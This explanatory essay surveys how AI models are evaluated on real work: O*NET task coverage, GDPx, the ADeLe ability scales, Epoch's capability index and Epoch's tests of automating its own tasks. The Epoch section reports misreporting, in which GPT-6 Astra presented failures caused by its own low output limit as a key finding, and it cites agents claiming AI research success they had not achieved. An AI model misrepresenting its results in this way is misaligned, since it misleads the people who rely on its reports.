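Both studies treat O*NET as a complete list of human work. For *TaskNet*, a separate Stanford project, Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) interviewed 132 workers in six occupations about what they do all day, to see what O*NET misses. Software helped turn the workers' 2,726 reports into 202 task statements, which analysts at the O*NET Center accepted. Their acceptance does not mean that O*NET has added the statements (Nordqvist, 2026, *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*).

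Of the 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in O*NET and 58 refined an existing entry. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026) mentions five tasks that AI has created or reshaped, including designing prompts and checking legal material written by a model.

O*NET had only 118 entries for the six occupations, but the 79 missing tasks seem to have less practical effect than those numbers suggest. The researchers set aside some workers' reports when building TaskNet, then checked both lists against them. O*NET contained 79% of the tasks in those reports and TaskNet contained 89%. This comparison favours TaskNet, because its list came from the same kind of interview as those reports. Against employers' job postings, the gap was only 2.3 points (72.5% to 70.2%). TaskNet had no match for a quarter of O*NET's entries, so interviews with about 22 people per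 occupation also miss some tasks.

Nobody knows whether other occupations have similar gaps. If they do, adding the missing tasks to O*NET could raise or lower the share of tasks with benchmark items, because benchmarks may already test some of them.

Some entries are too broad to be useful even when O*NET does include the work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) looks at the occupation closest to an AI researcher, whose first task is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Almost any five programming items would cover that task. Epoch AI proposes more than 60 narrower tasks for AI research alone, such as watching a training run for faults. A longer list would show more of what is untested, but it would also lower the coverage percentage even if the benchmarks stayed the same. Percentages based on lists with different levels of detail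 are therefore not comparable.

### The case for testing only the most valuable work

Both audits treat uneven coverage as a fault, but Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) disagree in *GDPx*. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries. They call it a mistake to build a general-purpose benchmark around shares of GDP or the O*NET list. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where very capable models pay for themselves quickly, so they think anyone tracking the progress of the best models should test those sectors.

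GDPx covers 11 domains: chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, hardware design, materials science, software engineering, AI alignment, and recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI). It deliberately omits government, real estate, and insurance. SemiAnalysis worked with 14 specialised data companies because it takes expertise to write a task that the best models fail for a good reason.

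The best model scored 12% in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 was the strongest overall and led in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading. GPT-6 Astra led in recursive self-improvement and materials science, and Gemini 4 Carbon in biology and software engineering.

A good argument for this approach is that a representative sample of office work would consist largely of routine tasks that several models already do well, and those tasks no longer help distinguish between the models. Kan and colleagues also point out that GDPval, still the general-purpose benchmark that developers report most often, dates from September 2025, before agents were in wide use.

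But the low score was intentional, as it was for Humanity's Last Exam, because Kan and colleagues aimed for tasks that the best models would rarely solve. They may have made the tasks too hard in some fields. Nearly every model scored exactly zero in finance and law, so a bank or law firm can't use GDPx to choose between them.

Some models have safety filters that block certain requests in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so scores in these domains don't measure ability alone. The filters lowered the overall scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Kan and colleagues concluded that Meta's Muse Wonder Full was the best cybersecurity model available. They also published a second ranking that leaves out all three domains. This second ranking is a better guide to ability, but the full ranking is useful for buyers who need work done in these domains, because a refusal leaves the work undone just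 as a failure does.

The choice of domains rests on a forecast about revenue, and evidence on current use is mixed. Bick and colleagues describe the use of generative AI at work as "widespread but shallow". Workers use it in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half of workers use it. This breadth is a reason to test a wide range of work, but it doesn't refute the forecast, because a survey of users does not measure spending. A few chip designers may pay more than thousands of people who occasionally ask for help with a letter.

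### Weights for different purposes

The dispute is partly about what a benchmark is for. An economist studying how AI may change employment, an investor choosing between AI companies, and a hospital each need different weights.

| Weight | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every task | Finding work that nobody has tested | A yearly task counts as much as an hourly one |
| Working hours | Estimating how much of people's working lives AI could affect | Ignores how much depends on each hour |
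| Wages | Estimating how much of employers' pay goes to work that AI can do | Undervalues low-paid work and omits unpaid work |
| Expected AI revenue | Following the best models in the markets where they may earn most | Depends on a forecast |
| A buyer's own mix of work | Choosing a product | Someone has to record that mix, and it may suit no other buyer |

The weight given to each kind of task also affects published rankings. Artificial Analysis gives coding 25% of the weight in its Intelligence Index, while computing and mathematics make up 7.6% of US employment. If a new model improved by 10 points on coding and stayed the same on everything else, its index score would rise by 2.5 points. With weights based on employment, it would rise by less than 0.8 points.

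No choice of weights can make up for missing tests. A firm that employs legal secretaries can use Mercor's map to find out which of their tasks have test items, but it will have to test the others itself.

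## ADeLe, which predicts new tasks from measured abilities

A firm may not have to test every task that the benchmarks leave out. If success on many kinds of work depends on a few abilities, such as understanding a text or reasoning with numbers, an evaluator could measure those abilities once and use the results to predict how well a model will do on untested tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried this with 18 abilities and 15 language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which Nature published in April 2026. They call their method ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels).

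### One ability and one difficulty

The simplest version of the idea assumes a single ability. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where a sets how sharply success falls as items get harder. The curve has the same S shape as Chatbot Arena's rating formula, with an item in place of the opponent. If a is 1, a model with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of success at difficulty 1, 50% at difficulty 2 and 27% at difficulty 3. If a is 2, the chances are 88%, 50% and 12%, so the items distinguish better between strong and weak models. A longer version of the formula adds a minimum for lucky guesses. With four answer options and a minimum of 25%, the 27% becomes 45%.

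Nobody knows the models' abilities or the items' difficulties at the start. A computer looks for the values that make the recorded answers most likely, so an item that only strong models get right gets a high difficulty. The estimates therefore depend on which models and items are in the data. Zhou and colleagues point out that the standard method also can't predict success on a new item, because an item has no difficulty estimate until some models have tried it.

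### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses item response theory to combine 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) and treats each benchmark much like one long item with its own difficulty. Few models have results on every benchmark, but the index can still compare models that were tested on different ones. If an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark and a new model only on a hard one, the index compares them through other models tested on both.

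*Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. These two values fix the size of a point, as the freezing and boiling points of water fix a degree Celsius. Epoch AI also publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an index value into an expected score. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the intervals come from assumptions in the model, as they do for IQ. A rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150.

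*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) compares the index with the time horizon used by METR, an evaluation group. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. It is easier to interpret than the index, but it requires tasks that people have timed. Epoch AI can include almost any benchmark in its index because the index isn't measured in human working time.

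Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which supports summarizing their performance with a single score. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also found a strong common factor in the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between Epoch's index and one built from different benchmarks, over 118 model versions.

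Part of this agreement comes from mixing old and new models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Shoe size and reading ability correlate among schoolchildren for a similar reason, because older children tend to have bigger feet and read better. A buyer usually chooses between models from the same year, whose scores on different tasks may be less correlated.

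### What one number leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also examines what remains in the scores after removing the common factor, and names the main remaining pattern after Anthropic's Claude models. A LessWrong post on a four-axis version of the index adds human test-takers and finds a bigger problem, which is that no single difficulty rating fits both people and models because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models.

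Even a perfect correlation between two tasks wouldn't show that a model can do both. Suppose three models succeed on 50%, 70% and 90% of letters, and on 5%, 7% and 9% of tax returns. The correlation is 1, yet the best model gets 91% of the returns wrong. A correlation shows whether models that do better on one task also do better on the other, but a customer needs to know how often a particular model succeeds. Models that tie on the index can also differ on real work, as Epoch AI found when it tested two of them on its own tasks.

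Factor analysis is the usual way of finding hidden abilities in a table of scores. In a 2026 post defending its approach, the ADeLe Team also argues that this method misses any ability that all the models in the table have, or that none of them has, because it works from differences between test-takers. The number of factors has also changed with the choice of models and benchmarks. One study of language models found three, another found one, and Epoch AI found two.

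### Eighteen scales for what an item demands

Zhou and colleagues therefore chose the abilities in advance. They wrote 18 rubrics, each of which rates one kind of demand in a test item from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high), with three example items for every level. Eleven rubrics cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover features that make an item harder without requiring more skill. "Atypicality" is high if a model's training data is unlikely to contain anything similar. "Volume" rises with the time a competent person would need, so an item with ten simple sums has more volume than an item with one, but requires the same level of arithmetic. A separate measure, "unguessability", records how likely a guess is to be wrong.

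GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, which are divided into 63 tasks. For each item and scale, it used the rubric and step-by-step reasoning to assign a level. This produced 289,944 ratings, far more than people could have made at a reasonable cost.

One of the items is a medical question about a 58-year-old man. These are its ratings:

| Level | What the question demands |
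|---|---|
| 5 | Knowledge of applied sciences, including medicine |
| 4 | Knowledge of natural sciences |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality |
| 2 | Attention, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, knowledge of formal sciences, volume |
| 1 | Verbal expression, judging what one does and doesn't know |
| 0 | Abstraction, social cognition, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, knowledge of social sciences |

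An evaluator can compare these demands with a model's abilities on the same scales. Suppose a model has an ability of 4 on all 18. With a = 1, the formula for a single ability gives it a 27% chance of meeting the demand for applied knowledge, 50% for natural science and 98% for each demand at level 0. Zhou and colleagues combine such chances as follows:

S = ((x₁^r + x₂^r + … + x₁₉^r) / 19)^(1/r)

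The first 18 values of x are the chances for each scale, and the last is the chance of a lucky guess. A smaller r gives more weight to the model's weakest points, and 0.25 worked best. With no chance of a lucky guess on the medical question, the formula gives a 66% chance of success. That seems too high, since good reading comprehension can't make up for missing medical knowledge. For their main results, Zhou and colleagues instead trained a statistical model on each language model's record to learn which shortfalls matter.

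### From test results to an ability profile

To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues use the items that demand it, except those that demand more of something else. They then plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The ability score is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.3 for natural science, based on 3,785 items.

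It answered about 62% of those items correctly. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest items would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and so its ability score, would stay the same. This is an advantage over a benchmark average, which depends on the mix of easy and hard items. Unlike a value on Epoch's index, the ability score also doesn't depend on which other models were tested.

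The highest ability scores are less certain. Some exceed 5, although the rubrics group everything above that level together. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues assume that every model fails completely at an imaginary level 20 and give this point half the total weight. A score of 7 therefore depends on that assumption as well as the model's answers.

The 15 models were six from OpenAI, five of Meta's Llama models and four smaller ones trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Larger models generally had more knowledge. Models that reason at length before answering were better at logic and mathematics and, more surprisingly, at social cognition. But the social cognition scores are based on only about 300 items. The gains between the two largest Llama models, with 90 billion and 405 billion parameters, were small on nearly every scale.

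### What well-known benchmarks demand

The same ratings can show whether a benchmark measures what its designers intended. Zhou and colleagues say a benchmark lacks sensitivity if its items cover only a narrow range of levels on the intended scale, and lacks specificity if success also depends on other abilities. For example, a Chinese civil service exam that its compilers described as a test of logical reasoning also required several kinds of knowledge.

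The ADeLe Team later gave validity scores to 14 benchmarks. SciBench, a set of university science problems, scored highest at 40%. MMLU-Pro got 17%, and nine others, including the LSAT law school admission test, got 0%. The score appears to be the share of a benchmark's listed scales that it is claimed to measure and does measure, which is two out of five for SciBench.

Those zeros overstate how flawed the benchmarks are. A benchmark can fail because its items are all similarly difficult, which is a fault in a test meant to track progress over many years but may be fine in one that checks a fixed standard. The percentages also penalise tests that draw on a mix of abilities, even though most real work needs several at once.

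The profiles are more convincing as an explanation for conflicting claims about whether language models can reason. One of the DeepSeek models got nearly everything right on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but only 61.8% on the easier half of OlymMATH, a collection of olympiad-style problems, and 13.3% on the harder half. GSM8K is at the low end of the reasoning scales, while the two OlymMATH sets centre on about levels 3 and 4. The results fit a model whose success rate falls steeply within that range, so neither the highest nor the lowest score proves that it can or can't reason.

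GPQA, a set of expert science questions, mostly requires knowledge, though developers often cite scores on it as evidence of reasoning. Its harder "Diamond" subset requires slightly less reasoning than the full set.

Zhou and colleagues also discuss *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely publicised paper in which models failed on larger versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. They attribute the failures mainly to volume. Moving ten discs takes at least 1,023 moves, and a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish without a mistake only about 36% of the time. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on what one means by reasoning, and someone could fairly argue that reasoning includes carrying out a long procedure without errors.

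### How well the predictions work

For each language model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The forest uses an item's 18 ratings and its unguessability to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly. They compared it with two predictors that use the question's text. One is a random forest that uses averaged word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent word meanings), and the other is a small Llama model trained further to make the same estimate.

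The main measure is AUROC. It is the chance that, given one item the model got right and one it got wrong, the predictor gives the higher probability to the right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| Items to predict | ADeLe | Trained Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
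| Tasks left out of the training data | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

ADeLe has no advantage over the trained Llama on familiar tasks, but its accuracy falls less on unfamiliar ones. Once the items have ratings, training ADeLe's random forest takes four seconds on a laptop, while training Llama takes 300 hours on a graphics processor.

ADeLe's probabilities were also fairly accurate. On unfamiliar benchmarks, its predicted success rates differed from the actual rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained Llama. An evaluator might use it to estimate the success rates in a buyer's weighted score without testing every task. The buyer would still have to supply the weights, and the error for any one kind of work could be much larger than the average.

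Microsoft, one of the organisations involved, reports in its summary, *ADeLe*, that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. The preprint reports an AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o, but this is for familiar tasks and is not a percentage of correct predictions. GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.852 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.826 on unfamiliar benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Like o1, the leading models of 2026 reason before they answer, so its results are probably a better guide to them than GPT-4o's.

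A single rough difficulty rating provides a more demanding comparison. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5, and trained a predictor on that number alone. The predictor scored 0.729 on familiar tasks, well below ADeLe. On unfamiliar benchmarks it scored 0.699, less than 0.05 behind ADeLe and slightly ahead of the trained Llama. It slightly outperformed ADeLe for two of the DeepSeek models.

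The 18 scales add information, but for work unlike anything in the training data, a single impression of difficulty provides most of the benefit. Zhou and colleagues expect better results once the test covers more combinations of demands. That seems reasonable because the 20 benchmarks often overlap little in what they require, but it still needs testing.

### A language model as the rater

ADeLe depends on GPT-4o's ratings. To check them, five people rated 50 items on each scale, with three people per item, and then met to settle their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus was 0.86, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is the usual threshold for good agreement. The people's agreement with each other had averaged 0.83 before the meeting.

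All five raters co-wrote the paper and knew the ideas behind the rubrics, so other people might agree less. GPT-4o also made some large errors, such as giving a question about the results of fertilisation a 4 for applied science when the raters gave it a 0.

GPT-4o rated the questions and was also one of the models tested, so it might underrate the difficulty of questions it gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues found almost no correlation on average between its rating errors and its wrong answers. When they repeated the work with DeepSeek-V3 as the rater, the AUROC on unfamiliar benchmarks fell only from 0.747 to 0.739. With a much smaller Llama model, it was 0.714. The method therefore doesn't depend on GPT-4o, though language models could still share some rating errors.

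### Why these 18

Zhou and colleagues adapted their scales from earlier lists of human, animal and machine abilities, and they say the list isn't final. Their results suggest it could be much shorter. Six of the measures, including logical reasoning and unguessability, reached an AUROC of 0.742 on unfamiliar benchmarks, almost the same as with all 19. But the most useful measures differed between families of models, so a list chosen for one family may suit another less well.

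Some of the predictive power has little to do with ability. Atypicality, volume and unguessability alone reached 0.742 on familiar tasks and 0.644 on unfamiliar benchmarks. This supports the complaint that benchmark scores depend heavily on how designers write their questions. It also means that accurate predictions don't prove that the measured abilities are real.

The ADeLe Team replies that checking the scales against models' actual results matters more than the initial choice of scales. It contrasts this approach with the OECD's capability scales, for which experts assign the levels. The reply is fair if the scales are used only for prediction. But an ability profile can explain why a model fails only if the scales correspond to something in the model, and other sets of scales might predict just as well.

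The levels are harder to defend. As a rule of thumb, a group of 1,000 people should almost always include someone who can solve a level 3 item, and a level 4 item should need a group of 10,000. Zhou and colleagues did not test this by giving the items to people. They also say that doubling an item's level halves the log-odds of success, but this doesn't hold for their S-shaped curves. With a slope of a = 1 and an ability of 4, the log-odds are 3 at level 1 and 2 at level 2, a drop of only a third.

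### Old models and short answers

The most capable of the 15 models, o1, dates from 2024. It answered 84% of the items correctly, and few items were hard enough to show where it would start to fail. The leading models of 2026 are far stronger. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric for items rated 5+, which would extend the scales to 10 without changing the lower levels. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that the first version predates much more powerful models and agents, and has asked other researchers to help build the next one.

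The test would still not resemble office work if its questions were harder. Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks that need long answers or have several valid answers, so that automatic grading would be reliable. This rules out drafting a lease and much of the other work customers buy these systems for. The models also answered in text, without having to search through files or recover from an earlier mistake.

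The volume scale accounts for some of the difficulty of longer work, but an agent's success also depends on its harness and on whether it notices its own errors. A rating of the original request misses many of these demands because they appear only once the agent has started. ADeLe's results are therefore good evidence that abilities can help predict answers to new questions, but much weaker evidence about how likely an agent is to finish a day's work.

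### Extensions in 2026

Some later work addresses the weak link between the levels and human performance. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) starts with items that people have actually answered, then uses a language model to adjust their results to the whole world's population. If p is the estimated share of people who would succeed, the level is

L = log₁₀(√10 / p)

on a scale where each level is ten times as hard as the last. An item that 1 person in 1,000 can solve gets a level of 3.5. This replaces a rule of thumb with an estimate, though the adjustment again relies on a language model's judgement.

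Others have used the scales for different purposes. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to pick small subsets of benchmarks that need fewer resources to run. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the approach from what a model can do to what it tends to do.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies a related method to jobs. Its scales include working memory, which Zhou and colleagues left out because they thought it revealed little about AI systems. Most adults could meet a level 1 demand, and only a small minority could meet a level 5 demand. ADeLe treats levels as comparable across scales, but this paper doesn't assume that level 4 is equally difficult on every scale. Avoiding that assumption seems safer for a firm comparing a job's demands with a model's abilities one scale at a time, but it gives less justification for combining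 the scales into a single prediction.

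## Epoch AI's test of models on its own work

Choosing an AI system for one firm is easier than ranking systems for everybody, because the firm knows which tasks its staff do and can find out how long they spend on each. This gives it the list of tasks and the weights that a general benchmark lacks. It can then give a model some of those tasks and see whether the results are good enough to use. Epoch AI did this with its own work in 2026, in a series of tests called the Epoch Automation Reports.

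### Three tasks in February

The project grew out of Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), in which the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over parts of his job to AI. Ho argues that benchmark designers favour tidy tasks with clear answers so they can run their tests automatically and often. He points out that GPT-5.2 had already matched the human experts on GDPval while AI's effect on the economy remained small. This is a fair reason to try the models on ordinary work as well, even if the grading is less rigorous. It is only weak evidence against GDPval, since firms can take years to reorganise their work around a useful technology.

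Ho picked three tasks that he expected to be hard for AI and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each. A task counted as done only if he would use the result himself.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | When Ho expected a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface of an economic model with over 40 parameters | A working website with wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
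| Write an article from survey data | A readable article with many small errors | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website | Main text copied to Substack, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 two rounds of feedback on the article, with about forty comments. The model added the graphs and links missing from its first draft but also introduced new problems, and Ho decided that rewriting the article from scratch would be easier than fixing it.

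The third task is dull work that takes a person about two hours. While ChatGPT's agent was attempting it, the cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled post to more than ten thousand subscribers. Sending the post would have harmed Epoch much more than leaving a draft unfinished, but a plain success rate would count each as one failure.

The three failures were on tasks chosen for their difficulty, so they don't show that AI couldn't do any of Ho's job. He was already using GPT-5.2 instead of Google for most searches.

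### Eleven tasks and a new hire's context

The October 2026 test was larger and more systematic. As Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe it, the researchers Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six leading models 11 tasks from five areas of Epoch's work:

- graphic design
- short research reports
- interactive data tools
- research on AI data centres
- research design, such as planning experiments

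Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Much of the difficulty was in finding the relevant context and using the tools. GDPval largely removes this difficulty by providing complete instructions and attaching the files.

Epoch graded the results by hand, using rubrics based on what it expects of its employees. A model's score on a task is the share of the rubric's criteria that its work meets, and a score of 100% means Epoch would be content to automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

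The models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. In one design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a graph too crowded to read easily. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

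### Why 65% is a failed task

Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. A rubric score gives partial credit, but a report with a wrong conclusion isn't 65% as useful as a correct one. Someone has to find and fix the faults before Epoch can publish the report.

How much time the model saves depends on which criteria it missed. Suppose a task takes an employee eight hours, and checking the model's attempt takes an hour and a half. If the missing 35% of the criteria account for 35% of the labour, repairs take 2.8 hours and the employee saves 3.7 hours. If they account for 80% of the labour, repairs take 6.4 hours and the employee saves only six minutes. An employee who gives up on the draft, as Ho did with the article, loses the hour and a half spent checking it.

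The second case may better describe some of Epoch's tasks, because the models tended to meet the easier criteria. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against taking 65% to mean that models are 65% of the way to automation, in either time or difficulty.

Some mistakes also undermine the parts of the work that look right. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on how much text those models could generate so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities, when they were caused by the limit it had set.

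If, for example, 22 of 100 runs return nothing and 39 return a correct answer, the success rate is 50% among the runs that finished but 39% if the blanks count as wrong answers. Raising the limit might change either figure. The models that reason longest would also tend to reach the limit most often, so a comparison based on such a pilot could rank a stronger model below a weaker one.

A grader using a rubric might still give credit for running the experiment, recording the results and writing them up clearly. But a manager who acted on the write-up could be worse off than one who had no pilot. The fault is also harder to spot than a cluttered graph, because the reader has to check the settings and the blank answers as well as the conclusions.

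Another Epoch experiment suggests that this was not an isolated case. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describes a test in which agents tried to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of that technique's performance gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

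If models misjudge their own results, they are also poorly suited to grade them. The Center for AI Safety had similar trouble with its automatic judge of freelance projects, so Epoch's hand grading, though slow, is hard to replace.

### The chart task that Epoch removed

Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because it had become too easy. Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. That level of reliability is enough for simple charts because a person can check them quickly, but it would not be enough for sending posts to subscribers.

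The finding that no model met the standard on any task covers only the tasks left after Epoch removed one that a model could do. If Epoch had kept the chart task and given Fable 5.1 full marks for it, the model's plain average over 12 tasks would have been only slightly higher, at about 68% instead of 65%, but the number of tasks ready to hand over would have risen from zero to one.

The effect could grow if Epoch keeps removing tasks as models master them and adding harder ones. The average may then stay near 65% for years while models take over more and more of the work. A firm that repeats such a test should also keep a list of the tasks it has removed. That list is probably more useful to its managers than the average, because they can see from it which tasks they can delegate.

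### A tie on the index and a gap of 17 points

Epoch tested newer models three weeks later. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that once again none of six models met the employee standard on any task.

| Developer | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1: 65% | Claude Fable 5.2: 82% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra: 65% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% |

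The change from October to November measures progress only to the extent that the tasks and grading stayed the same. The gap between the two November models is easier to interpret. It is striking because the two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The index alone would have given a buyer with work like Epoch's no reason to prefer either model.

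With only 11 tasks, some of the gap could be luck. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average difference would have a standard error of about 6 points, and a 5-point gap could easily be chance. The 17-point gap is nearly three times the standard error, so Fable 5.2 is probably better at this kind of work.

Hong also found that two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect of a contractor, but not as well as it would expect of an employee. The same work can therefore pass or fail depending on whom the model is meant to replace. A firm that already pays contractors and checks their work could reasonably use the contractor standard.

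On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had difficulty picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These observations may help Epoch's staff more than the scores do, because they show which problems to look for in a draft.

Another test from the same month put the two models in the opposite order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their 206 tasks, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. They described Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. The two results are compatible because Epoch's tasks involve design and research for publication, while GDPx covers specialised fields such as chip design. But a chip designer who bought a model based on Epoch's ranking could easily choose the wrong one.

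### How much another buyer can learn from it

The test is good evidence for Epoch's own purposes because its staff do the tasks regularly, the models work with realistic tools and information, and the people who set the standard would have to rely on the results. A general benchmark can only approximate most of these conditions.

Eleven tasks are a small sample, even of one organisation's work, since Epoch AI's list of tasks for AI research alone has more than sixty. A high average on the eleven would not show how well a model would do on the rest, and the eleven may over-represent tasks the researchers found interesting to test.

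One attempt per task also gives little evidence of reliability. A model that succeeds ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as low as 74%, because a model with that rate would succeed ten times in a row about 5% of the time. To be equally confident that the rate is at least 95%, a firm would need 59 successes in a row. That many attempts may be practical for charts, which take a minute each to check, but hardly for research reports.

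The main expense of a test like this is people's time. Six models and 11 tasks produce 66 pieces of work to grade. If each took an hour, roughly what GDPval's graders needed for one comparison, one person would need more than eight working days to grade a full round, in addition to the time spent writing the tasks and rubrics. Developers release new models every few weeks, so the results can be out of date soon after the grading ends. A buyer can avoid much of this work by using public benchmarks to choose two or three models and testing only those.

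Epoch's graders know the house style, so they can tell when a chart would look out of place on Epoch's website, which an outside grader might miss. But another organisation might like a dense graph that Epoch would reject. People judging whether AI can do their own jobs may also grade its work more harshly than a colleague's, or more leniently if they are enthusiastic about AI. A firm can reduce this bias by mixing employees' finished work with the models' attempts and hiding who made what, although graders may still recognise the work of familiar colleagues.

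Including employees' work would also show whether the standard is realistic. Ho usually gets many comments from colleagues on a draft, while the models in the October test had one attempt and no feedback. A new employee under the same conditions might well score below 100%. The scores measure the gap between the models' first drafts and finished work, which may be larger than the gap between their first drafts and a person's.

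Meeting the standard on all 11 tasks would not mean that a model could replace the staff who do them. Ho expects people to shift to work that models still do badly. For instance, Epoch's staff prepare questions before recording a podcast. If a model wrote better questions, the hard part would become understanding the answers and asking good follow-ups.

Ho also cautions that his results are weak evidence about other occupations, and that people who use AI more heavily may get better work out of the same models. He suggests that people in many fields run similar tests on their own jobs. An accountancy practice could take a few reconciliations and client letters from last year, remove the confidential details, and, before seeing any model's attempt, write down what would make each one acceptable. Its scores would not be comparable with Epoch's, but the practice would know which of those tasks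 it could give to a model.

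## The proposal to treat language models as amplifiers of their users

Epoch AI gave each model a task and graded the output, as most benchmarks do. These evaluations use the assistant framing, in which a language model is a separate helper to whom someone hands a task. In the amplifier framing, a language model is a tool that extends what its user could do alone, so the evaluation should cover the person and the tool together. *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants*, an online post about AI safety, goes further and proposes that developers train models to be amplifiers.

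### Predicting what the user would have done

The post describes an amplifier as a function:

(current state + user volition) → new state

The state might be a document, a codebase or an email inbox. The system infers the user's volition, or will, from their stated intentions, earlier interactions or clues in the state itself. It then predicts what the user would produce with more time, energy or money.

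Under this proposal, a model asked for an essay on the American Civil War predicts the essay the user would write after several hours of research. If asked to book a Thai restaurant that the user will love, it predicts the steps the user would take after choosing very carefully. The question "How are you doing?" doesn't fit this approach well, because an amplifier has no separate self to ask about.

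### From a short story to a film crew

How far the prediction departs from real life depends on which extra resources the system assumes. The post works through four cases, all about a user who wants a piece of fiction they will really like.

In the simplest case, the user works alone for a few hours and the system predicts the resulting short story. This is autocomplete on a scale of hours instead of seconds. The user could write the story, so the prediction can be compared with a real result. But the story will be amateurish, and this training can never make a model better than its users.

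If the user has a year to write a short story, the system has to extrapolate, because hardly anyone spends that long on one. The post mentions Iterated Distillation and Amplification, in which developers train a model to imitate a person who has little time but can ask the model for help, then repeat the process with the improved model. In effect, the person delegates parts of the job to copies of themselves, who delegate in turn. If each copy works for an hour and passes on four pieces, five rounds of delegation add up to 1,365 hours, or about eight months of full-time work. However, no copy remembers the whole job, as a person writing a novel normally would.

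The user can also spend money to hire people. A budget of $1,000 might pay for a writing class, an editor and a few illustrations, and $1 million might pay for a team to make a film. These people have their own aims and some may deceive the user, so a system that predicts the outcome accurately has to learn to simulate deception too.

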